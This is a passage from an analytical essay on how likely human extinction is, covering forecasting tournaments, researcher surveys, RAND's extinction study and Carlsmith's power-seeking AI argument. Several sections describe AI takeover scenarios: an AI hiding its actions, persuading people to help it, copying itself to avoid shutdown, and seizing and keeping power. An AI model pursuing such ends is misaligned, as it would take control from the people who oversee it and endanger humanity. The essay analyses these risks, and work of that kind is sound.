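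The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to reduce different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, so the superforecasters did not treat a risk below 1 per cent as too small to bother with. But they could only divide the money among existential risks, and might have preferred to spend it on something else, such as a hospital.

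### How the forecasters have done since

The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts are now mostly a record of what people believed in 2022. They can still help show whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers had become known.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

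The experts' better forecasts on AI don't show that they were also closer to the truth about extinction, because they did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate only on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

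The institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy and their long-run forecasts for any of the risks. In its separate survey of the public, better forecasters tended to give lower risks, but the public respondents as a group were far less accurate than the tournament's participants.

Even the participants' short-run forecasts were only modestly accurate. The typical participant did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, which is a reason to prefer the group medians to any one person's number. But taking a median helps by cancelling out individual errors, so it doesn't correct an error that most participants share.

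AI has moved faster than the superforecasters predicted, which might lead them to raise their estimates of extinction. A survey after the tournament gives little evidence of how much more they would fear AI itself. In it, 78 of them estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that could replace human labour, or transform the world as much) arrived by 2070. Their median was 1 per cent, about four times the 0.225 per cent they gave to extinction from AI without that assumption. However, the 1 per cent covered extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters had already given 1 per cent to extinction from all causes before the survey.

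### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side in the tournament changed the other's views much in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The institute then ran a smaller experiment with people who disagreed as sharply as possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts spent eight weeks on the question in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried experts were recruited through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median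 worried expert spent 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 per cent at the start to 0.12 per cent at the end, while the worried group's fell from 25 per cent to 20 per cent. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not the reason for the change.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and the two agreed on more than you would expect from their headline numbers. The sceptics gave a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95 per cent of economically important fields, and the worried group gave 88 per cent. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years and included a large fall in population or widespread misery, the median was 30 per cent for the sceptics and 40 per cent for the worried group.

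Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, whether it would remain hard to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. One of the best candidates was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between them by about 1.2 percentage points. Both groups also found it informative whether their peers would change their minds, which suggests that they were partly taking their views from those around them.

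One reader of the results argued that the worried group should have become less confident, because when a long argument about the future fails to persuade intelligent people with good records of prediction, that is strong evidence against it. Another answered that the worried side needs longer arguments because it predicts a break with the past, while a sceptic can point out that nothing of the kind has happened. Both points have some merit, but the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions settled within two years, so their resistance to an argument about 2100 is weaker evidence against it.

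Even the sceptics' forecast, a 0.12 per cent chance, is 12 times Buffon's threshold for treating a risk as zero, and it covers only AI. Many of the sceptics called their own forecasts worryingly high.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked larger numbers of AI researchers about the same danger. In 2022, it asked them to divide 100 per cent among possible outcomes for humanity if machines one day matched human abilities. The median probability for an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was 5 per cent. In its 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published on AI, between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10 per cent or more.

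These figures are higher than the tournament's, but the questions were slightly different. An outcome can be as bad as extinction without killing anyone, and the 2022 question had no deadline and was conditional on the technology arriving. The format also made very low probabilities awkward to enter. Someone who thought extinction had one chance in a million would have had to give 0.0001 per cent to that outcome and divide 99.9999 per cent among the others, which is harder than writing 0 or 1 per cent.

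Still, the surveys are good evidence that some people outside a small group of worried people take the risk seriously. They are weaker evidence about its size, because researchers can write machine learning papers without being skilled at estimating the chance of a war, a pandemic or a collapse of government.

### Who answers

In a 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term risks from AI, the median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that AI systems acting against their makers' wishes would drastically reduce the value of the future. People who think a danger is real are more likely to study it, so the survey would have included hardly anyone who put that chance at one in a million.

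The same problem affects the tournament. About 42 per cent of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in extinction risks. The organisers warned that the experts did not represent their fields. Surveys by post or email are open to the same objection. Only 17 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2022 AI Impacts survey took part.

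The usual reply, and the best available, is that the superforecasters came from a different pool and still gave a total of 1 per cent. But they weren't a perfect control group. One participant remembered a team-mate who believed that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another remembered someone who estimated that fewer than 100 humans were yet to be born. Careless answers like these can shift a median in either direction.

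Selection also can't explain why participants who gave higher risks for AI tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons too, although these dangers have little in common. Perhaps some participants had noticed a weakness in civilisation that makes every disaster worse. But a general tendency to see the world as dangerous or safe would produce the same pattern, and in that case their estimates for the different risks would not be independent evidence.

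### How the question is put

Rewording a question can change an estimate by much more than the gap between experts and superforecasters. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. It then asked for the odds as "1 in so many", and gave examples such as 1 in 300,000 for the lifetime risk of being killed by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. The median fell to 1 in 15 million.

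The second answer is 750,000 times lower and is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. The institute changed the odds and the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. Either way, most respondents evidently had no settled number in mind.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that asking for odds would have a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because most experts had already considered the question and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that the effect could still be large. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the superforecasters would put the chance of extinction at 1 in 100,000 and the experts at about 1 in 170,000. The experts would then be the less worried group, and their estimate would be below both old thresholds.

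These factors are invented, and the real effect might be close to nothing. But participants in the tournament had some encouragement to give high numbers, because the background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 per cent.

Wording can also make people too dismissive. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes how David Manheim asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. They tended to say it was impossible. He pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged them to name a fundamental reason why a disease could not. By the end, only one still called it impossible, now arguing that public health services would always stop it in time. The others had given such a disease zero probability because they had never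 seen one.

### Forecasting what has never happened

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from thousands of similar houses. Human extinction has no such reference class, so the estimate depends largely on which comparison is used instead. In the 2023 experiment, the sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived, and either comparison may be the wrong one.

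The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are sceptical of predictions about AI, conclude that people should not make such forecasts at all. They argue that the estimates are too uncertain, and have too little evidence behind them, to act on.

Beard and colleagues give plenty of support for the first half of this argument. They reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. About 45 per cent of the sources relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. They rated individual judgement "very low" and simple surveys "low" for handling uncertainty. Every method they examined scored low on at least one of their four tests.

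Models and historical data do not necessarily help. Two teams estimated the risk that research on dangerous strains of influenza would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but their estimates differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

Near misses can supply some of the missing evidence. Suppose an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4 per cent chance of hitting the Earth each year. There is a 67 per cent chance that none will hit in a century, and if none did, someone who counted only impacts would underestimate the danger. Counting the asteroids that narrowly missed as well gives a better estimate. The same method can show how close the world has come to nuclear war, but a near miss for extinction itself is harder to recognise.

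A good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve the problem either. Forecasting contests often use the Brier score, which for a single event is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1 per cent chance, another gives it one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Their scores differ by 0.0001. If they give 60 and 70 per cent to an event that does happen, their scores differ by 0.07, which is 700 times as much. People become superforecasters by being right about events of the second kind, and their scores barely reflect whether they can tell a 1 per cent chance from one in a million.

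Testing that ability would take many questions. If a forecaster gave 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, we could begin to suspect that her figure was too high, because if she were right there would be only a 5 per cent chance of that result. The same test for forecasts of one in a million would need about three million events.

Beard and colleagues still think the estimates are worth having, since people have to decide which dangers to work on and whether a measure against one makes another worse. In 2020 they recommended structured methods, in which experts exchange reasons and revise their estimates, and noted that superforecasters had not yet tried to predict human extinction. The tournament did much of what they had asked for, but two groups still disagreed after hearing each other's reasons.

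Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a good reason not to base a policy on the difference between 1 per cent and 6 per cent. But it counts equally against a sceptic's claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

### How wrong the estimates would have to be

The thresholds are so far apart that even a badly wrong estimate can be on the same side of some of them as the true risk. The table shows how many times too high each estimate would have to be for the true risk to equal the threshold.

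| Estimate | Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 1 in 6 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 330 trillion |
| Tournament experts, 6% | 600 | 8,700 | 120 trillion |
| Superforecasters, 1% | 100 | 1,400 | 20 trillion |
| Sceptics in 2023, AI only, 0.12% | 12 | 170 | 2.4 trillion |
| Public, asked for odds, 1 in 15 million | Already below | Already below | 130 million |

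Nothing in the evidence suggests that the estimates are wrong by enough to bring the probability of extinction down to Monton's threshold. Even the public's lowest median estimate is 130 million times higher than that threshold, so a discounter who follows Monton has to take extinction seriously unless he can defend a probability far below what any of these groups gave.

The superforecasters' total would fall below Buffon's threshold if they had overestimated the risk by a factor of more than a hundred, and wording alone changed the public's answers by far more than that. Individual estimates also differ much more than the medians do. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate, and at least a tenth of the superforecasters gave it less than one chance in five million. Some participants gave exactly zero, and *Dispersion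 in the extinction risk predictions* counted such answers for AI, natural hazards and nuclear war.

The median superforecaster was much less worried than the median expert, but still put the risk of extinction this century well above the old thresholds. That is enough to put the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. But the people who agree on this were reading the same background material, and no one can check whether events that such people call 1 per cent likely happen once in a hundred times or once in a hundred thousand.

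## Whether anything could kill everyone

Nobody can check the forecasters' percentages, so a sceptic may prefer to argue about whether anything could physically kill everyone. About eight billion people live across the continents, on remote islands and in isolated communities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses "extinction" in its strict biological sense, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. People can also live without much of what modern civilisation provides, so destroying civilisation would not be enough to cause extinction.

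### The RAND study

In 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at the American think tank RAND, examined whether artificial intelligence could kill everyone. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single convincing scenario would refute it. Vermeer (2025) explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an opinion article for Scientific American, that they thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out with any tool it might use.

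They worked out how an AI might exploit three hazards often called existential (nuclear war, disease and climate change) and what obstacles it would face. They counted only the death of every human as extinction. They asked whether an AI that tried to cause extinction could succeed, not whether it would try.

They found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to kill everyone. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads in total. Even if an AI launched them all, there would be too few to target everyone or to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

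The researchers could not determine whether a disease could kill everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The forecasting tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people were left. To reach that point, more than 159 of every 160 survivors would also have to die. Many survivors would be in communities that had cut themselves off, so an AI would need some further way of reaching them. The researchers could not say whether this was likely, but they could not rule it out.

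The third hazard was the hardest for the RAND researchers to reconcile with their scepticism. They concluded that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But someone who deliberately mass-produced much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear what an AI would contribute, so the danger seems to come from the gases, whether or not an AI is involved.

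This weakened the hypothesis. Vermeer calls each of the scenarios "immensely challenging" to carry out, and says that none could happen by accident. To succeed, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and a way to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. He also thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

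The need for a deliberate attempt is only limited reassurance, because a person could supply the intention. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, which wouldn't require the AI to have goals of its own, or they could lose control of it.

The researchers also did not estimate a probability, and they doubted that such forecasts were much use for policy. But a sceptic who wants to set the risk to zero needs to know whether "immensely challenging" means one chance in a thousand or one in a trillion.

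### If the attacker has unlimited time

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on these dangers, replied that the RAND team should have concentrated on AI takeover rather than extinction. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country. The Netherlands, a nation of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that similarly took power over humanity, and kept it, could cause extinction later by any means and over any length of time. The group also saw no reason why a system far more intelligent than the researchers should limit itself to the three methods they had examined.

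This is a strong reply to part of the RAND argument. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to a sudden attack, but they would be much less of one to an AI that already held power, which would have centuries to find them and less need to hide.

But the Dutch example falls short of what the reply requires, which the group doesn't mention. The occupation ended after five years because outside armies defeated Germany, whereas the reply requires an AI that takes control of the whole world and never loses it. We can't estimate how likely that is by studying warheads or diseases. It depends on how capable AI systems become and what they aim at, which is a separate dispute. If humans did lose control permanently, that could well be an existential catastrophe before anyone died of it, and the size and spread of the human population would be no protection.

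### What humanity's survival so far rules out

The sceptic is on firmer ground with natural hazards. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species to set a limit on the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has discovered. If the rate of extinction is a constant μ per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

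P(survival) = e^(−μt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate μ were 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, or roughly 1 in 14,000, then μt would be 13.8 and our chance of surviving this long would be e^(−13.8), or about one in a million. We can therefore be almost certain that the true rate is lower. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would give us a 10 per cent chance of having lasted this long, so we can be fairly confident that the true rate is below that too.

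An earlier starting point gives a stricter limit.

| Humanity's record starts with | Years survived | Annual risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Annual risk that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

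Survivorship bias could make these limits too low, because people who had died out would not be here to calculate them. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, then any species that examines its own record will find a long one, however dangerous its world. To measure this bias, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues added a second random event to the model, the moment when a species becomes able to study its past. In the simplest version, this moment is equally likely to come in any year. However small they made that yearly chance, the 1 in 87,000 limit rose only to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000.

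The effect is so small because in a dangerous world, a species has to develop science quickly or it dies out first. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and typically need a million years to develop science. The few that develop it will have survived for only about 1,000 years on average when they do. Humans have survived at least 200 times as long, so we probably don't live in a world that dangerous.

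The bias becomes severe only if developing science early is close to impossible. If it takes exactly 200,000 years, every species that has science will have lasted that long, so its survival is no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million, apparently a slip). They argue that anyone who accepts that much luck can hardly rule out science coming early by similar luck. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing was evidently not fixed.

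The lowest of these limits, 1 in 870,000 a year, adds up to about 1 in 8,700 a century, just above Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. But these are upper limits, and other evidence suggests that the true risk is much lower. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or a chance of about 1 in 300,000 per century. Even if all of them would have killed every human, that risk is below both Buffon's threshold and Condorcet's. Species also die out one at a time, through competition or local changes in climate, but these causes hardly threaten eight billion people living on every kind of terrain.

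Asteroids are the best-measured natural hazard. Past impacts suggest that an object at least 10 km across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, has about a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in any given century. Astronomers have very probably tracked every asteroid of that size near the Earth, which lowers the estimate for the next hundred years to 1 in 150 million. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, assumes that such an impact would have at least a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, but stresses that scientists have not agreed that it could. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) makes the same assumption. Multiplying 1 in 150 million by 1 per cent gives a chance of extinction of 1 in 15 billion for the next hundred years.

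The 1 per cent is a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Even if every such impact killed everyone, the risk would be only 1 in 150 million, about a thousand times lower than Condorcet's threshold. Only someone with a threshold as low as Monton's would have to take it into account. This estimate leaves out comets, which are much harder to track because they spend so little time near the Sun. Newberry puts the chance of a catastrophic comet impact at about 1 in 120,000 per century, but his figure is for objects between 1 and 10 km across. NASA once estimated that an object of that size could kill a quarter of the world's population.

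The survival record limits only the risk from dangers that have not grown. Baum raised this problem for a civilisation that depends on global trade, and it applies to disease too, since air travel can spread an infection that would once have died out in a valley. The limits still help test claims about natural risks that modern conditions may have increased. Someone who says that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping us out each year must hold that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as it was for our ancestors, or at least 870 times on the strictest limit. The 200,000-year record is no guide to the risk from nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens.

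### Nuclear winter and climate change

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that man-made risks are far larger than natural ones, and offer a rough calculation. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their limit of 1 in 14,000 for the annual risk from natural causes.

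The one-in-a-thousand figure is the weak point. A nuclear war would threaten people far from the explosions mainly through nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities causes harvests to fail. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues had earlier predicted less soot and milder effects. Even five billion deaths would leave almost three billion people alive.

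Oman's higher guess gave a very severe nuclear winter a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction through nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074 per cent, about seven times higher. If Oman is right, nuclear winter cannot explain their figure even if a very severe one were certain, so they either had some other effect of war in mind or were too pessimistic. A sceptic can reasonably say that nuclear war is very unlikely to cause extinction directly.

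He can say much the same about climate change. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C, which makes the most extreme outcomes less likely than they once seemed. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both conclude that the direct risk of extinction from warming is very low.

On the other side, a 2019 model by Schneider, Kaul and Pressel suggests that at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, roughly three times today's level, a type of low cloud that cools the Earth could break up, adding another 8 °C of warming. The researchers were very unsure of this. Kemp and colleagues rightly say that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases, and they argue that warming could make other disasters more likely. But nobody has described how ordinary warming would kill people in the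 coolest places on Earth, so the sceptic has the stronger case on direct extinction.

### Engineered pandemics

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, give several reasons to think that no disease will kill everyone. Such a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and defeat every countermeasure. Diseases also often become less deadly as they become better at spreading. But they note that disease has wiped out other species, including a rat on Christmas Island, and that European diseases killed 98 per cent of the Western Abenaki in North America. Someone who designed a pathogen would not be bound by the trade-offs between deadliness and spread that arise in evolution.

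They tried three ways of putting a number on the danger.

| Method | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, engineered pandemics only | 1 in 50 |
| Extrapolation from past terrorist attacks | About 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from past wars | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Accidents and misuse in research on dangerous pathogens | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 12,500 |

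The lowest figure is based on an official-style risk assessment of laboratory research, which put the chance that an accident in the United States would start a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent a year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would cause an existential catastrophe. They call this last number "somewhat arbitrary" but consider it very conservative. As with Grilo's estimate for nuclear war, the result depends mostly on a factor that nobody has measured.

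The extrapolations use a power law. In past attacks with chemical and biological weapons, attacks that killed ten times as many people were about three times rarer. If that pattern held at every scale, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year and a 10 per cent chance that such an attack eventually leads to extinction, the risk of extinction is about 1 in 700,000 a year.

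The calculation extrapolates a very long way, from attacks that killed few people to one that kills five billion. Most biological attacks have killed nobody or a handful of people, and the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. Grilo's objection that power laws set no upper limit on deaths applies here too. But the data come from attackers who lacked the means to do much worse, and better technology may change that. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons explicitly to cause extinction.

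The survey is weaker still, because it was informal and people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are unlikely to be a fair sample. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* therefore sets it aside and averages the estimates from the other two methods to get about 1 in 22,000 per century. That risk is small enough to ignore under Buffon's threshold but not under Condorcet's.

Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* that the estimates of 1 to 3.3 per cent common among effective altruists are too high, and that Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models do not overcome the reasons for doubt. He also complains that he has struggled to get anyone to tell him exactly what the threat is. People who fear misuse have good reason to be vague, but this leaves outsiders unable to check the claim. Ord's 1 in 30, which is above the top of the whole range, deserves some suspicion on these grounds.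 However, showing that 3 per cent is too high is far from showing that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, and the RAND team could not dismiss the danger even though they set out expecting to.

### Collapse without recovery

So far the test has been whether anyone survives, but a catastrophe can also be existential if the survivors never rebuild civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the chance of avoiding extinction from the chance of rebuilding.

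The survivors' prospects depend heavily on where they are. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people at random, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, and most of the 800,000 survivors worldwide would be alone. If it spared a few islands, the survivors would include whole communities with their doctors, farmers and tools.

The RAND researchers warned that even a viable population might die out because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. If the survivors lived much as early humans did and took 10,000 years to rebuild, natural hazards would have at most an 11 per cent chance of wiping them out, using the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year. With the limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, the chance would be at most about 1 per cent. A long dark age therefore looks survivable if natural hazards are the only threat, but the survivors might also still face whatever caused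 the collapse.

Surviving a catastrophe is easier than rebuilding civilisation afterwards, and there is almost no evidence about rebuilding, since no global industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. This matters most for nuclear war. Even Grilo's figures for a nuclear detonation in war and a worldwide food shortage after it would give about a 5 per cent chance of a global famine over a century. The resulting risk of permanent collapse would be below Buffon's threshold only if fewer than one such famine in 500 permanently ended civilisation. A sceptic may believe that, but can't support it by pointing out that people live on remote islands, because this suggests only that some people would survive.

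If the threshold for negligible probability is 1 in 10,000 per century, a sceptic can dismiss asteroids and probably natural hazards in general. There is also a good case for dismissing nuclear war and ordinary climate change as direct causes of extinction, but a much weaker one for dismissing the permanent collapse that a nuclear war might cause. For engineered pandemics and AI, the physical evidence shows that killing everyone would be very hard, but it doesn't establish that the probability is below the threshold.

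## Whether the argument about AI multiplies out to almost nothing

Killing every human would be very hard even for a hostile AI, but people could permanently lose control of their future without dying out. The best-known argument that AI might bring this about has six premises. A sceptic can accept that each is possible and still think the chance of all six being true is too small to matter.

### Six premises

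Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, gave a probability to each premise of an argument about what he calls APS ("advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware") systems. These AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Such a system could be dangerous without hating anyone, because money, computers and influence are useful for almost any goal. If its goals were badly chosen, it might take these resources and resist people who tried to stop it.

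All the premises concern the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | What it says | Probability | Chance that all so far are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Difficulty | It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
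| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate of the overall probability to more than 10 per cent, without publishing new figures for the separate premises. He asks readers to treat all the numbers as tentative. His central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood, and when he used the lowest and highest figures he found plausible for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent.

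He has already built a good deal of optimism into his figures. He gives a 60 per cent chance that the difficulty premise is false, partly because developers might remove most power-seeking simply by training against it whenever they see it. He also thinks $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the loss of all human power.

### How low the numbers would have to go

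Suppose a sceptic thinks each of these six probabilities is twice as high as it should be. Halving all six divides their product by 64, which brings 5.1 per cent down to 0.08 per cent. That is still eight times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Dividing each by three gives about 1 in 14,000, just below the threshold. To reach Monton's 1 in 2 quadrillion, the sceptic would have to divide each by more than 200.

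The next table shows how low the premises must be on average for the product to equal each threshold. (The average here is the number that gives the threshold when multiplied by itself once for each premise.)

| Number of premises | Average for 1 in 10,000 | Average for 1 in 2 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 0.0008% |
| 6 | 22% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 46% | 5.3% |

Six premises are therefore too few to make the overall probability negligible unless some of them are individually very unlikely, and at least one philosopher thinks some are. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the results. The reviewers included Tarsney, Thorstad, and Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance.

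| Premise | Carlsmith | Tarsney | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 55% | 30% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 50% | 30% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 75% | 98% |
| All six | 5.1% | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

Garfinkel was more sceptical than Carlsmith about almost everything, but his total is still 40 times Buffon's threshold. Thorstad's total is about 1 in 4.5 million, which is well below the thresholds of both Buffon and Condorcet but about 440 million times Monton's. Thorstad thought APS systems more likely to be possible than Carlsmith did. His total is so low mainly because he put difficulty at 0.1 per cent and disempowerment at 0.5 per cent.

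Carlsmith's total would fall below Buffon's threshold only if he adopted Thorstad's figures for both difficulty and disempowerment. Changing only the figure for difficulty would lower the total to about 1 in 7,800, which is still slightly above the threshold. Changing both would lower it to about 1 in 620,000.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some of Carlsmith's critics think his method makes the risk look too small. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people can make an event seem unlikely by listing stages it must pass through. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver described six stages Donald Trump had to pass through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2 per cent chance of winning it. Trump was the nominee a year later. Roughly even odds sound like a cautious guess for each stage, but over six stages they multiply to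 about 2 per cent.

Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky on what he considers the main mistake. When people estimate the probability of a later stage, they should assume that every earlier stage has happened, but they tend to keep picturing the world as they saw it at the start.

When stages tend to happen together, multiplying their separate probabilities can greatly understate the chance of them all happening. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe by nature. If it is dangerous, each of six stages has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and if it is safe, each has a 10 per cent chance. Each stage then has a 50 per cent chance overall, and multiplying six of those gives 1.6 per cent. The true chance of all six is half of 0.9⁶, or about 27 per cent, since the safe case adds almost nothing.

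People are also reluctant to call anything 90 per cent likely. In late March 2016, prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 75 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this implied something like an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. Anyone who won't use numbers that high can bring the probability of almost anything close to zero by adding stages.

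The third problem is that an event can happen without going through the listed stages. Carlsmith says this makes his own product a lower bound. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system lacking one of the three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out disasters in which people misuse an obedient AI, which are a separate risk.

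He also tried a version with only three premises, in case using more was driving his total down. He gave 65 per cent to APS systems being possible, 35 per cent to the difficulty premise without first assuming strong incentives, and 20 per cent to disempowerment on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6 per cent, close to the original. This is only mildly reassuring, because he had already spent a long time thinking in terms of the six premises and was trying to keep his answers consistent.

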